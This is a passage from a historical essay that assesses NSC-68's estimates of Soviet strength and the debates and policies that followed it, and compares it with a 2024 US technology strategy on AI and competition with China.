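Acheson later said that "Korea saved us". In his memoir, he doubted that the government could have done anything like what it did if North Korea had not attacked. He had a stake in this account, but the evidence from the spring of 1950 supports it. Truman told reporters on 4 May that the next defence budget would be smaller than the current one. Later that month he encouraged his budget director, Frederick Lawton, to keep asking questions about NSC-68, and said that the programme was not as large as some people seemed to think. Nitze recalled that even in June Truman still hoped to keep defence spending at about $12.5 billion. In Nitze's view, the president agreed with both NSC-68 and the case for a balanced budget, and had not yet realised that they were incompatible.

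Some increase was likely even without the war. The Joint Chiefs and the service secretaries had endorsed the paper, which made Johnson's ceiling difficult to defend, and Truman's political opponents would have accused him of weakness if he had rejected the paper outright. An extra $5 billion a year, the most the senior officers had at first imagined, seems a reasonable guess for what Truman might have accepted. The political scientist Robert Jervis similarly argued in *The Impact of the Korean War on the Cold War* (1980) that high American defence budgets would probably not have come about without the Korean War.

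The Korean War alone might not have produced the same buildup. Truman could have paid for a limited war in Asia, then cut the forces when it ended, as the United States had done after 1945. NSC-68 gave officials a reason to spend much of the money elsewhere, on air power, atomic weapons and divisions for Europe. Two years after the armistice of July 1953, the United States was still spending about $43 billion a year on defence, three times as much as before the war.

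## How the estimates and the buildup turned out

Mid-1954, the critical date in NSC-68, passed without a Soviet attack. That proves little, because NSC-68 had not predicted one and the United States had spent nearly four years arming against it. Later evidence about Soviet bombs, bombers, divisions and decisions is a better test of NSC-68's estimates, though much of it emerged only after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

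### Bombs and bombers

The table compares NSC-68's forecast with later figures. The Soviet figures come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. The American figures come from a Department of Energy fact sheet (1993).

| Year | Soviet bombs forecast for mid-year | Soviet bombs, later estimate | American bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
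| 1950 | 10–20 | 5 | 299 |
| 1951 | 25–45 | 25 | 438 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | 50 | 841 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 120 | 1,169 |
| 1954 | 200 | 150 | 1,703 |

The Soviet figures are still uncertain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation treats all such counts as estimates because governments keep their weapons programmes secret. If the figures are for the end of each year, as these counts usually are, the Soviet Union had about 135 bombs in mid-1954, two-thirds of the forecast, and reached 200 during 1955. Even the low ends of the forecast ranges for 1950 to 1952 were too high.

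An error of about a year is small, considering how little the forecasters knew. Ojserkis recounts in the doctoral thesis *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race* that the CIA began parachuting agents into the Soviet Union only in late 1949, and that a later CIA chief of Soviet operations thought nearly all of them had ended up under Soviet control. Analysts guessed at aircraft production partly from the floor area of known factories. The CIA's paper of April 1950 did better than NSC-68 because it was less precise. Its range for mid-1954 proved correct, and so did its range of dates for the two-hundredth bomb.

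NSC-68 was right that the Soviet Union would have more than enough bombers. According to Ojserkis, Soviet factories were mass-producing the Tu-4 by 1948 and built more than 1,000 in the next six years. But a Tu-4 could reach most American targets only on a one-way flight. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, the Soviet Union first had aircraft able to deliver bombs to America in 1954. The first Soviet bombers designed for intercontinental range, the M-4 and the Tu-95, entered service only in the mid-1950s, and in small numbers. A government planning to destroy its main enemy might well sacrifice the crews on one-way missions. Still, it is doubtful that the Soviet Union could have put 40 to 60 per cent of its bombs on American targets in 1954, so the real critical date was probably some years later.

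The United States had about 60 bombs for every Soviet one in 1950 and about 11 in 1954, but its numerical lead grew from fewer than 300 bombs to more than 1,500. As hydrogen bombs joined the American stockpile, its total explosive power rose from 9.5 megatons in 1950 to 339 in 1954 and 2,880 in 1955, according to the Energy Department. NSC-68 had predicted that the United States would lose the benefit of its atomic superiority as the Soviet arsenal grew. Whether that happened depended less on the ratio of bombs than on how much damage a president was willing to accept from the smaller Soviet arsenal.

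### The Soviet army in Europe

Nitze had told Oppenheimer that the West faced more than 200 Soviet divisions. A few years later the usual figure was 175. Ismay, NATO's first secretary general, gave that number as the alliance's estimate in *NATO the first five years 1949-1954* and believed it had hardly changed since 1947.

In *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* (1982), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that only about a third of the 175 divisions were at full strength. Another third were partly manned, and the rest had little more than a skeleton force. Soviet divisions were also much smaller than Western ones, about half of the army's transport was still horse-drawn, and many soldiers were clearing mines, rebuilding factories or dismantling German industry. He concluded that the troops who could have invaded Western Europe did not greatly outnumber those who would have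 opposed them.

Soviet figures confirm that the army had shrunk. In the Naval Historical Center's *Stalin's Cold War Military Machine* (1991), the military analyst David Isby reports that it fell from 590 divisions in 1945 to 158 in 1948, when the armed forces had 2,874,000 people. Only 29 divisions were stationed in the forward areas, including the Soviet zones of Germany and Austria. The 1946 Soviet war plan for Germany, which Moscow published in 1989, ordered the forces there to hold off a Western attack until reinforcements arrived. That does not fit the Joint Chiefs' informal belief in early 1950 that the Soviet Union could launch a major attack from a standing start.

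Isby nonetheless warned against calling this a defensive army. The Soviets had turned many divisions into regiments that could quickly become divisions again, and American planners in 1946 expected them to have 270 divisions facing Europe after a month of mobilisation. The plan began with defence to buy time for an offensive. Moscow also had a reason to publish it in 1989, because Mikhail Gorbachev was then presenting Soviet strategy as defensive.

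Ojserkis answers Evangelista more directly. He accepts that a Soviet division had about half as many men as a British one, but calculates that even with the estimates halved, the Soviets had 2.5 to 8 times as many men as the Western armies in Europe. The wide range shows that the calculation is rough. His other points are stronger. The German army of 1940 and 1941 relied more on horses than the Soviet army of 1950 did, the T-34 tank was better than the American Sherman, and by 1949 Soviet troops in eastern Germany were holding large field exercises. The Soviet navy was weak, but that would have mattered little in a campaign lasting a few weeks.

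Evangelista seems right that 175 divisions was a misleading number and that a sudden dash to the English Channel was unlikely. But if the Soviet Union had taken a few weeks to mobilise, it would probably still have had the larger army, so NSC-68's claim that the West could not defend Europe in 1950 holds up fairly well. The size of the remedy is not as well supported, because Nitze judged how many divisions the West needed against a Soviet total that counted skeleton units as full ones.

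### What Stalin wanted

The best evidence for NSC-68's view of the Kremlin comes from Soviet documents on the Korean War, many of which Russia released in the 1990s. They show that the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, wanted to invade the South and that Stalin refused him in 1949. On 30 January 1950, the day before Truman ordered the review that led to NSC-68, Stalin cabled his ambassador in Pyongyang that he was ready to help Kim, provided the plan did not involve "too great a risk".

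Stalin approved the attack when Kim visited Moscow in April. According to a Soviet summary of their talks, he thought the communist victory in China and his new alliance with Mao had improved the chances of success. He also thought the Americans were inclined to stay out, especially now that the Soviets had the atomic bomb. He insisted that Mao agree first and warned Kim not to expect Soviet troops. Soviet advisers then helped write the plan.

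This directly supports Nitze's belief that the bomb had made Moscow bolder, which Kennan had doubted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* goes further and treats the invasion as vindicating Nitze. But Stalin's conduct fits Bohlen's view of him at least as well. He let an ally attack a weak country that he expected the United States to abandon, and he kept his own army out of the war. Ellis (2026), in *The United States and the Causes of War*, calls the conflict a civil war that quickly became international. Her description is compatible with the Soviet documents, since the war was Kim's idea and Stalin made it possible.

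The documents also suggest a cheaper way to prevent the invasion than a general buildup. American troops had left South Korea in 1949, and in January 1950 Acheson publicly placed the country outside the American defensive perimeter. Stalin's decision depended on his belief that Washington would not fight. A clear commitment to South Korea, with a small force to make it credible, might have changed his mind.

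There is much less evidence that Stalin planned to conquer Western Europe. He was certainly hostile, and he had not accepted permanent coexistence. Isby quotes him telling Yugoslav communists in April 1945 that the Soviet Union would recover in fifteen or twenty years "and then we'll have another go at it". But Ojserkis finds that the Soviet Union was not preparing for a war with the West in the late 1940s, and that most American analysts judged this correctly before the Korean War. He points to Soviet spending on civilian projects such as housing and the Moscow metro. The metro is weak evidence, because Muscovites had sheltered in it from German bombs. The war damage is convincing, since the Soviet Union had lost 32,000 factories and 65,000 kilometres of railway track. It was also still fighting partisans in Ukraine and the Baltic states.

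Stalin's opinion of atomic weapons also weakens the idea that a growing stockpile would tempt him to strike first. Ojserkis reports that he often remarked that atomic bombs would not decide a general war. The Soviet embassy in Japan had told him that the effects at Hiroshima and Nagasaki were smaller than outsiders believed, and the physicist Peter Kapitsa had attributed much of the damage to flimsy houses. Stalin may have been trying to hide his fear, since he was spending heavily on his own bombs. But if he meant what he said, he had little reason to expect that 100 bombs would defeat the United States.

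Officials' forecasts after the invasion were much worse than those in NSC-68. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, chairman of the National Security Resources Board, told Truman that on current trends the Soviets would have "complete command of the world situation" by 1953, if not 1952. But Stalin died in March 1953, and in June Soviet tanks had to put down an uprising in East Germany.

Approving the invasion of South Korea was arguably Stalin's worst mistake. Truman thought so, and told a journalist in January 1953 that without the invasion the United States would have disarmed as it had after the First World War. That was an exaggeration, but the invasion brought about much of what Stalin feared, including a NATO with a real army and a move to rearm West Germany.

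### The historians' quarrel

When the government released NSC-68 in 1975, Washington was again divided over Soviet strength. In November 1976 a new Committee on the Present Danger, with Nitze among its leaders, began campaigning for more military spending and against the arms control policy of the time. The historian Samuel Wells therefore had current as well as historical reasons for writing *Sounding the Tocsin* (1979), the first detailed critique of NSC-68 after its release. He argued that its drafters wrote it to win support for a buildup they already wanted, and that they exaggerated both Soviet strength and Soviet willingness to risk war. He also argued that the paper had little effect on spending until the Korean War.

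John Lewis Gaddis and Nitze replied separately in *NSC 68 and the Soviet Threat Reconsidered* (1980). Gaddis, a historian of the Cold War, focused mainly on the relation between ends and means. Kennan had assumed that American resources were limited, so he had ranked the country's interests. NSC-68 assumed that the economy could supply far more, which made choosing seem less necessary. In Gaddis's view, it ended up defining American interests by the Soviet threat, so Moscow could create an American interest in any place by threatening it.

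Nitze denied that NSC-68 had changed American objectives. He argued that NSC 20/4 had already set them in 1948, and that the Soviet bomb and the communist victory in China had shown that the existing means were inadequate. He was largely right about the objectives, but NSC-68 also dropped NSC 20/4's warning about excessive military spending. Gaddis's criticism applied mainly to the choice of means, which Nitze himself said was new.

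Leffler's *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), a history of Truman's national security policy, changed the debate by showing that Truman's officials had sought a large margin of power over the Soviet Union well before 1950. In the early years they worried less about a Soviet invasion than about poverty, weak governments and revolution in countries whose resources might pass into the Soviet sphere. NSC-68 proposed spending more on an existing policy. Leffler thought that policy wise in Western Europe and Japan, where it rebuilt industrial societies and tied them to the United States, but foolish in much of Asia and elsewhere in the developing world, where officials treated local conflicts as contests with Moscow.

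Leffler's division fits the evidence well. The weakest principle in NSC-68, that a defeat anywhere is a defeat everywhere, did little harm in Germany, which was important by any standard, but it was a poor guide in Indochina. Ojserkis describes the increase in aid to the French there as an important step towards the later American war. Bohlen later blamed an "overinterpretation of Communism's goal" for the 450 bases that the United States had in 36 countries by 1955.

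### A temporary lead

A country with an advantage that will soon disappear may be tempted to use it. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined how this affected American officials, who realised in 1949 that their lead in atomic weapons would not last. By his account, they feared a period when the Soviet Union would be dangerously strong, but they also saw that the United States might have a period when it could take more risks than it could later.

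NSC-68 had rejected preventive war, but the idea was more popular in Washington than most historians had assumed. In a roundtable for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, Jervis identified this as one of Trachtenberg's main claims. Support was particularly strong in the Air Force. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, Gentile (2000) quotes a general who advised, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Air planners saw bombing as a way to win a war, and since no defence could stop every bomber, they wanted to destroy enemy aircraft on the ground.

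Eisenhower took the question of preventive war seriously too. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the arms race went on without limit, the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. He drew back from this, and in late 1954 his administration adopted a policy that explicitly rejected preventive war and acts intended to provoke one.

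Trachtenberg also found that American leaders' attitudes to risk followed the military balance. In the winter of 1950–51, with Chinese troops advancing in Korea and the buildup barely started, they feared a wider war and avoided attacking China. By the spring of 1953 they had far more bombs and bombers. In May the National Security Council agreed that if the United States had to expand the war, it would strike China directly and use atomic weapons.

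The armistice followed in July. Eisenhower and Dulles credited their atomic threats, but Stalin's death appears to have mattered more. The Soviet leadership had decided to end the war by 19 March, two weeks after he died and well before the May decision. Fear of a wider war may also have influenced the Chinese.

The larger test of superiority was whether it would make the Soviet Union retreat. In *Making Grand Strategy* (1999), Trachtenberg argues that this was the real aim of NSC-68. He rejects the view that the paper was a plan for containment, because its drafters wanted enough power to push the Soviets back without fighting. On this reading, NSC-68 did not set the course of American policy, because the government paid for much of the buildup but never tried to carry out the strategy behind it. Drew, by contrast, credits NSC-68 with providing the framework for American security policy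 through most of the Cold War.

Both men have a point, since they are describing different parts of the paper. NSC-68's alliances, forward forces and high peacetime spending lasted for decades. The paper also held out the hope of using superior power to roll back Soviet control, but the United States gave up that hope when the first opportunities came. It did not intervene when East Germans rose up in 1953 or when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956. It had nearly nine nuclear weapons for every Soviet one that year, by the Energy Department's count and the later Soviet estimate, but no president was willing to accept the losses that a war over Hungary would have brought.

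Nitze and Acheson, who had shaped the policy, were unhappy about this. Nitze complained in January 1953 that the United States was turning into "a sort of hedge-hog", hard to attack but no threat to anyone at a distance. Acheson told Truman that Eisenhower was weak. In 1954 Nitze argued for "taking increased risks of general war" to get a satisfactory settlement with Moscow. NSC-68 had said in 1950 that the United States was not prepared to threaten the use of its atomic superiority, so a larger lead had evidently made him more willing to risk war. Trachtenberg thinks few people now regret that the government ignored him.

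American superiority did not stop Soviet risk-taking either. Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's eventual successor, demanded in 1958 that Western troops leave West Berlin, and in 1962 he put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union that year, by the CNDP's figures, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Some historians credit that superiority for the withdrawal. Others point to the larger American conventional forces around Cuba, and to President Kennedy's pledge not to invade the island and his secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis also supports Trachtenberg's concern about shifting balances, because Khrushchev deployed the missiles partly to make up for Soviet nuclear inferiority.

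The Soviet armed forces also grew, from 2.9 million people in 1948 to 5.8 million in 1955, according to figures Khrushchev published in 1960. It is unclear how much of this growth was a reaction to the American buildup, since Stalin had approved the Korean invasion before American spending rose. NSC-68 expressed the hope that Western strength would lead the Kremlin to accommodate itself to the free world, but in the short run the Kremlin doubled its forces.

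### What Eisenhower kept and changed

Officials began revising NSC-68 before Truman left office. The Office of the Historian's *United States National Security Policy* collects the papers of two reviews, NSC 114 in 1951 and NSC 135 in 1952, and the memoranda in which Bohlen and Nitze argued over them. By September 1952 the official view of Soviet behaviour had moved some way towards Bohlen's, with less weight on a deliberate Soviet attack and more on the Kremlin's caution.

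Eisenhower kept much of the buildup. American troops stayed in Germany and Korea, the alliances grew, and military spending never fell back close to its level before the Korean War. Ojserkis finds that Eisenhower accepted roughly the same share of national income for defence as Truman had.

Eisenhower made two large changes. He refused to plan for a single year of greatest danger, because he expected the conflict to last for decades and thought that forces built in a rush would be wasteful and out of date. He also returned to the older fear that excessive spending could damage the country as surely as military weakness could. His policy paper of October 1953, NSC 162/2, presented a sound economy as part of national security.

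Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to hold down the cost. The Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to fewer than 900,000 in 1960, while the nuclear stockpile grew more than tenfold. NSC 162/2 directed that in a war the United States would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". This was nearly the opposite of NSC-68's plan to depend less on atomic weapons. Eisenhower doubted that any war with the Soviet Union would stay limited, and he wanted the threat of retaliation to be frightening enough to prevent one.

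Eisenhower's approach was much cheaper, and no war came. But it did not solve the problem of piecemeal aggression that NSC-68 had identified, which is essentially why Kennedy's administration returned to larger conventional forces in 1961.

### Arms control under superiority and near parity

NSC-68 argued for negotiating from strength, which implied that good agreements would come once the West was clearly ahead. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons from 1950 until well into the 1960s, but in that period it signed no agreement limiting the size of the American or Soviet arsenal.

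The Soviet Union and the West also reached a few agreements of other kinds. In 1955 Soviet troops left Austria in exchange for the country's neutrality. This was one of the changes Acheson had asked for in 1950, though it came after Stalin's death. It left Austria a neutral state between the blocs, an arrangement NSC-68 had called unreal for Germany and Japan. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

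Events in 1955 suggest that American superiority brought Soviet concessions that Washington then failed to use. In May the Soviet Union accepted Western proposals for ceilings on the size of armed forces. It also offered to allow some inspection posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields, though this fell well short of full inspection. Four months later the American delegation put all its earlier positions on hold, including those Moscow had accepted.

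The first limits on nuclear forces came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. One treaty restricted defences against missiles. A second agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with more launchers and the United States with more warheads and bombers. Moscow had little reason to accept a freeze while it was far behind, because a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent. The *Arms Control* entry adds another reason. Nuclear weapons made Moscow confident it could deter an attack, and Khrushchev came to believe that a nuclear war would destroy communist and capitalist countries alike.

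Satellites were a cause as well as parity. By 1972 both sides could use them to count missile silos, which removed much of the old dispute about inspectors on Soviet soil. American governments still did not give up on superiority. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes American nuclear policy throughout the Cold War as a continuous search for it. Supporters of negotiation from strength can fairly point out that the 1987 treaty abolishing an entire class of missiles followed a new American buildup. But by then neither side had an advantage comparable with the American lead of the 1950s, and the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted to cut its military burden.

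### Two later warnings

Nitze helped write the Gaither Report, which came from a panel that Eisenhower had asked to study civil defence. The panel submitted it in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The report warned that the danger could become critical in 1959 or early 1960, because Soviet intercontinental missiles might by then be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. It recommended spending about $44 billion over five years, half of it on fallout shelters. The forecast was badly wrong. In 1961 satellite photographs helped show that the Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers ready. The panel was right that American bombers were vulnerable, since few could take off at short notice, and the Air Force began keeping more on alert. Eisenhower rejected most of the report's other recommendations, including the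 shelter programme.

In 1976 the CIA let outside critics, known as Team B, reassess its evidence on the Soviet Union. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet objectives, and Nitze was a member. The panel concluded that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that within about ten years it might have enough superiority to pursue its aims much more aggressively. The panel was partly right about Soviet military doctrine, and Soviet missiles did become more accurate. But it forecast about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the number the Soviets had, and the CIA later found that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed from about 1976. When the panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that Moscow might have deployed one that American intelligence had missed. By 1986, Gorbachev was in power and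 looking for ways to reduce the arms race.

### The case that the buildup worked

Supporters of NSC-68 can point out that the Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe or fought a general war with the United States, and that the Soviet system collapsed from within, as both NSC-68 and Kennan had sought. Montgomery's *A Strategy for Winning the Cold War* (Vandenberg Coalition, June 2026) credits NSC-68 with reorienting American grand strategy for a generation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Grand Strategy* (2015) calls American engagement since 1945 profoundly productive for both the United States and the wider world.

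The argument is strongest for the forces in Europe. Before 1950 the American units in Germany were an occupation force without armour or air power of their own, and NATO was mostly a promise. Korea had shown that Stalin would support an attack if he expected the United States to stay out. After 1951 he could hardly have expected that in Germany, where any invasion would have run into several American divisions. This security helped West Europeans rebuild and helped France accept a rearmed Germany. The troops were useful even though Stalin had no plan to invade. As Ojserkis argues, intentions can change much faster than armies, so it was reasonable to worry about the imbalance even while the risk of war was low.

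It is harder to show that the buildup had to be so large, or that the nuclear lead had the effect NSC-68 expected. We cannot test whether $25 billion a year would have been enough in the 1950s instead of $50 billion. A smaller programme with the same American divisions in Germany might have deterred Stalin just as well, because his conduct in Korea suggests that his test was whether Americans would fight.

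It is also uncertain how much the buildup contributed to the Soviet collapse. Competing with a much richer rival certainly strained the Soviet economy, which by many estimates was spending 15 per cent or more of its output on defence in the 1980s. But the collapse came some forty years after NSC-68, much later than Kennan had expected in 1947. The two nuclear arsenals were then roughly equal, and the United States lacked the clear military superiority that NSC-68 had described as necessary. By that time Soviet growth had stalled, the satellites were in debt, and Gorbachev had chosen not to use force to hold them.

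## A 2024 technology strategy modelled on NSC-68

Many strategists in Washington remember NSC-68 mainly as the plan that won the Cold War, though historians still argue over its estimates. In May 2024 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, published *Vision for Competitiveness*, a technology strategy modelled on NSC-68. It urges the United States and its allies to defeat China in a contest over AI and five other technologies. Its preface cites the "purpose, clarity, and structure of NSC-68" as the inspiration and quotes, with apparent approval, Acheson's remark about bludgeoning the "mass mind" of government.

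In a public discussion in June 2024, Ylli Bajraktari, the project's president, agreed that he and his colleagues had modelled the report on NSC-68. His interviewer was Nicholas Thompson, the head of *The Atlantic* and Paul Nitze's grandson. The Council on Foreign Relations published the transcript as *A Strategy for U.S. Competitiveness in Innovation*.

The project grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. Bajraktari, who also worked at the commission, credited it with 55 pieces of legislation and counted the CHIPS Act, which included $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, as part of the same effort. Schmidt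 founded the Special Competitive Studies Project in October 2021 to continue the commission's work. Its name recalls the Special Studies Project led in the 1950s by Henry Kissinger, who later declassified NSC-68.

Nitze's group had an order from the president and wrote in secret. Schmidt's group had no official standing, but it published its argument with well over a hundred footnotes, so outsiders could check it as soon as it came out.

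### Winning, losing and the years to 2030

In a 2022 report, the project had described what an American defeat would look like. China would dominate the economy of the future and collect trillions of dollars from the next wave of technologies. Authoritarian government would become the leading model, the internet would split, and the American armed forces would lose their technical advantage. The United States might also lose access to advanced chips.

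The Special Competitive Studies Project's *What Does Winning Look Like?*, the central chapter of the 2024 report, also describes victory as a world in which democracies are the most prosperous countries and no longer depend on vulnerable supply chains. Their innovations would offset their rivals' military spending and so deter attacks, and the internet would be open and resilient.

These pictures are hard to use as a test because the most likely result is somewhere between them. By the project's own account, the United States had already lost ground in 5G mobile networks, car batteries, hypersonic missiles and commercial drones, while American companies led in AI. The chapter doesn't explain how to decide whether such a mixture counts as winning.

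NSC-68 had a clearer goal, a fundamental change in the Soviet system. The Special Competitive Studies Project doubted that China's weaknesses would bring down the Communist Party, and Bajraktari expected the competition to be "ongoing". If they are right, the United States would have to keep its advantage indefinitely, which is a more modest goal than NSC-68's but might cost more.

The project called success between 2025 and 2030 "critical". Bajraktari went further, calling those years the most critical of the decade, "if not in this century". The period plays the same role in the project's argument that 1954 played in NSC-68's, but the project derived it differently. Nitze's group started from a forecast of the number of Soviet bombs and asked when there would be enough to do serious damage. Its forecast was about a year too early, which anyone with the figures could discover. The case for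 2025–2030 rests on Chinese goals, such as Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A government's target is weak evidence of when it will succeed, and the project named no capability that China would have in 2030 but not in 2029.

The project's treatment of Chinese weakness resembles another fault in NSC-68. It acknowledged China's slow growth, falling population and property crisis, then warned that these troubles might make Beijing more aggressive. That may be true, but if both strength and weakness make China dangerous, no economic news from China could reduce the threat.

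### Six technologies, with AGI among them

The Special Competitive Studies Project considered a lead in AI "necessary but insufficient". It named five other fields that would decide the contest: biotechnology, advanced networks, computing and microelectronics, new sources of energy, and advanced manufacturing. It expected the largest gains from combining these fields with AI, for example in drug design or factories run by software.

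The project forecast AI agents that could pursue goals, remember more, use digital tools and carry out plans. This was a good forecast, since such agents were in wide use within two years. The project expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come later. It described AGI as one or more models that could do virtually any task and had more knowledge than all of humanity, though it acknowledged that the definition was still changing. It did not predict a date, and thought AGI might come through cumulative progress rather than a single breakthrough.

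The project wanted a national task force on AGI, drawn from Congress, the executive branch, industry, universities and civil society. The task force would do four things:

- assess how close the United States and its rivals were to AGI, and what was holding them back
- prepare workers, schools and the rest of society for its effects
- propose rules for developing and using it
- arrange joint research and common standards with allies

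The third task covers misuse and other risks, but the project warned against letting risk dominate discussion of AGI while competitors were trying to reach it first. In a footnote, the project conceded that unstable interactions between different companies' agents could be "catastrophic", but it expected terms of service to prevent them at first.

AGI is one item on a long list in the report, but Bajraktari gave it more weight in person. When Thompson asked what worried him most, he chose China getting ahead in AGI over a Chinese takeover of Taiwan or breakthroughs in quantum computing and fusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built his whole case around that fear in an essay published the same month.

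### What the project kept from NSC-68

The 2024 report's table of contents is recognisably modelled on that of NSC-68, and its introduction borrows a phrase. NSC-68's first chapter, in the text that Drew reprints, attributes a change in the distribution of power to "two complex sets of factors". The 2024 report uses the same words to describe the arrival of AI and the rise of technology as the main field of rivalry with China.

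| NSC-68 | *Vision for Competitiveness* | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Background of the Present World Crisis | Same title | Four rivals instead of one |
| The Fundamental Purpose of the United States | Same title | Adds the competitive market and a survey of American strengths |
| The Fundamental Design of the Kremlin | "Fundamental Designs" of Beijing, Moscow, Tehran and Pyongyang | Moved from the opening chapters to an annex |
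| Atomic weapons and their international control | Technological trends, including AGI | No chapter on control agreed with a rival |
| Four courses of action | Three courses of action | War has gone |
| Buildup of political, economic and military strength | Mobilisation of technological, economic and military strength | "Technological" replaces "political" |

The project called its four rivals, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the "Axis of Disruptors". It described their alignment as a marriage of convenience, held together by dislike of the American-led order. This is more careful than NSC-68, which barely allowed for a communist government that disobeyed Moscow. But elsewhere the project divided the world into democracies and autocracies and claimed that American freedom "strikes at the very core" of its rivals' authoritarianism. This repeats NSC-68's argument that the idea of freedom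 is contagious, and like NSC-68 it overlooks how an authoritarian government can limit that idea's spread. China's censorship of the internet may be a sign that the Communist Party fears free societies, but it also helps the party live alongside them.

According to the annex on Beijing, the party aims to make China the leading power "in every domain". The annex cites speeches by China's leader, Xi Jinping, and figures on military spending, which is better evidence than NSC-68 gave in its two paragraphs on the Kremlin. The claim is also smaller than NSC-68's, because a country can want to be first without needing to destroy every free society.

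The three courses of action follow NSC-68 closely. The Special Competitive Studies Project credited the present course with stronger alliances and new industrial policy, but judged that it had failed to deter Russia and Iran. It feared that repeated failures would encourage Americans to withdraw from the world, much as NSC-68 had warned that the policy of its day would end in isolation by default. It then rejected deliberate isolation, leaving mobilisation as the only remaining course.

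Dropping war from the list was sensible, since hardly anyone proposes attacking China to stop its research. But the comparison became lopsided. The project examined the political, economic, military and technological effects of the first two courses and set out their dangers at length, but it went straight from recommending the third to describing its benefits. NSC-68 had at least admitted that a buildup might provoke the Kremlin into war, whereas the project dismissed constant study of the risks of escalation as "counterproductive".

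### Research and factories instead of divisions

The strategy's largest change from NSC-68 is its call for the United States to build "innovation power", Schmidt's term for the ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technology quickly. Bajraktari argued that military, economic and cultural power were no longer enough without it.

The project had good reasons for this change. In 1950 the United States produced nearly four times as much as the Soviet Union but, according to NSC-68, had mobilised too little of that wealth. By 2024 it had the world's strongest armed forces and spent more on them than the next ten countries combined, but its economic lead over China was much narrower. The project put American output in 2023 at $27.4 trillion and China's at $17.7 trillion, a ratio of about 1.5 to one. Adjusted for China's lower prices, the Chinese economy is larger. China's share of world output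 in advanced industries had risen from 3 per cent in 1998 to 25 per cent in 2020. The United States and its allies were also buying about $1 trillion of strategically important goods a year from China and countries close to it, a dependence they never had on the Soviet Union.

Most of the recommendations therefore concern laboratories, factories and trade. The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted a White House council to coordinate technology policy, and national programmes modelled on the Apollo moon landings, each under a single manager. One of these would build fusion power plants within a decade. The Project also proposed more visas for skilled foreigners, trade agreements with allies, and export controls covering whole sectors or countries, so that Chinese buyers could not exploit gaps between narrower rules. Some of the targets look improvised. For example, one chapter proposes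 500 advanced factories and another proposes 1,000.

The strategy's main spending target was to raise federal research and development from 0.73 per cent of national output in 2022 to 1 per cent by 2030. At 2023 levels of output, the difference is about $74 billion a year. As a share of the economy, the programme is far smaller than the buildup it was modelled on. Nitze's private figure of $50 billion would have taken roughly another 15 per cent of 1950 output.

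But research was only part of the programme. The project also complained that the United States was funding its armed forces "as if it were a time of peace", and wanted them ready for crises in Europe, Asia and the Middle East at once. It acknowledged that money was tight but, like NSC-68, gave no overall cost, so readers of the 2024 report cannot tell whether it called for a slightly larger defence budget or a much larger one.

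### Nitze's grandson asks about the Cold War

At the June 2024 event Thompson raised an old criticism of his grandfather's paper, that it had helped create the Cold War it described. He asked whether a new version might do the same with China. Bajraktari answered that Beijing had announced its ambitions between 2016 and 2018, before the United States changed course. Zoë Baird, who had just left a senior post at the Commerce Department, did not see the choice as binary and emphasized building up American strengths more than fear of China.

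Thompson also asked why anyone needed a new NSC-68 when American companies had the best models and chips. Bajraktari pointed to solar power and 5G, where China had moved ahead while Washington paid little attention. These examples are a fair reply to complacency and support watching each technology closely, but they don't show that the American lead in AI was about to disappear.

In the sharpest exchange, recorded by the Council on Foreign Relations, Thompson recalled that Nitze had spent much of his later career negotiating arms agreements with Moscow, and asked whether Washington had a similar channel to Beijing in case AI developments became frightening. Bajraktari saw no clear purpose in such talks. He said that China had broken its promises on hacking and that, because private companies were developing the technology, it was unclear who would negotiate for the United States. Baird preferred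 to use every available tool.

Bajraktari's second point describes a real difference from 1950, when the government owned the bombs. His first point is weaker, because American officials had also accused the Soviet Union of breaking its word, and the two governments still reached agreements they could verify. The 2024 strategy follows Nitze's 1950 view that early talks could be little more than a tactic, and takes almost nothing from his later work as a negotiator.

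### Other appeals to NSC-68

The project was not the first to revive NSC-68. In 2007 Richard Cabrey, an officer at an American army school, proposed using it again for the war on terror. Strategists can probably learn little about al-Qaeda or China from a model that fits both.

O'Dowd (2021), in *Applying Critical Elements of NSC-68 to Contemporary United States Security Strategies*, cited Cabrey's work and applied the model to China. O'Dowd, an army lieutenant colonel, drew three lessons: concentrate on a single adversary, explain the risks of the alternatives, and use diplomacy, economics and information along with force. The project did the opposite of the first by choosing to confront four countries. O'Dowd also warned that too aggressive a strategy could itself lead to war, a danger the project did not address. He put diplomatic and economic measures first because China relied mainly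 on those.

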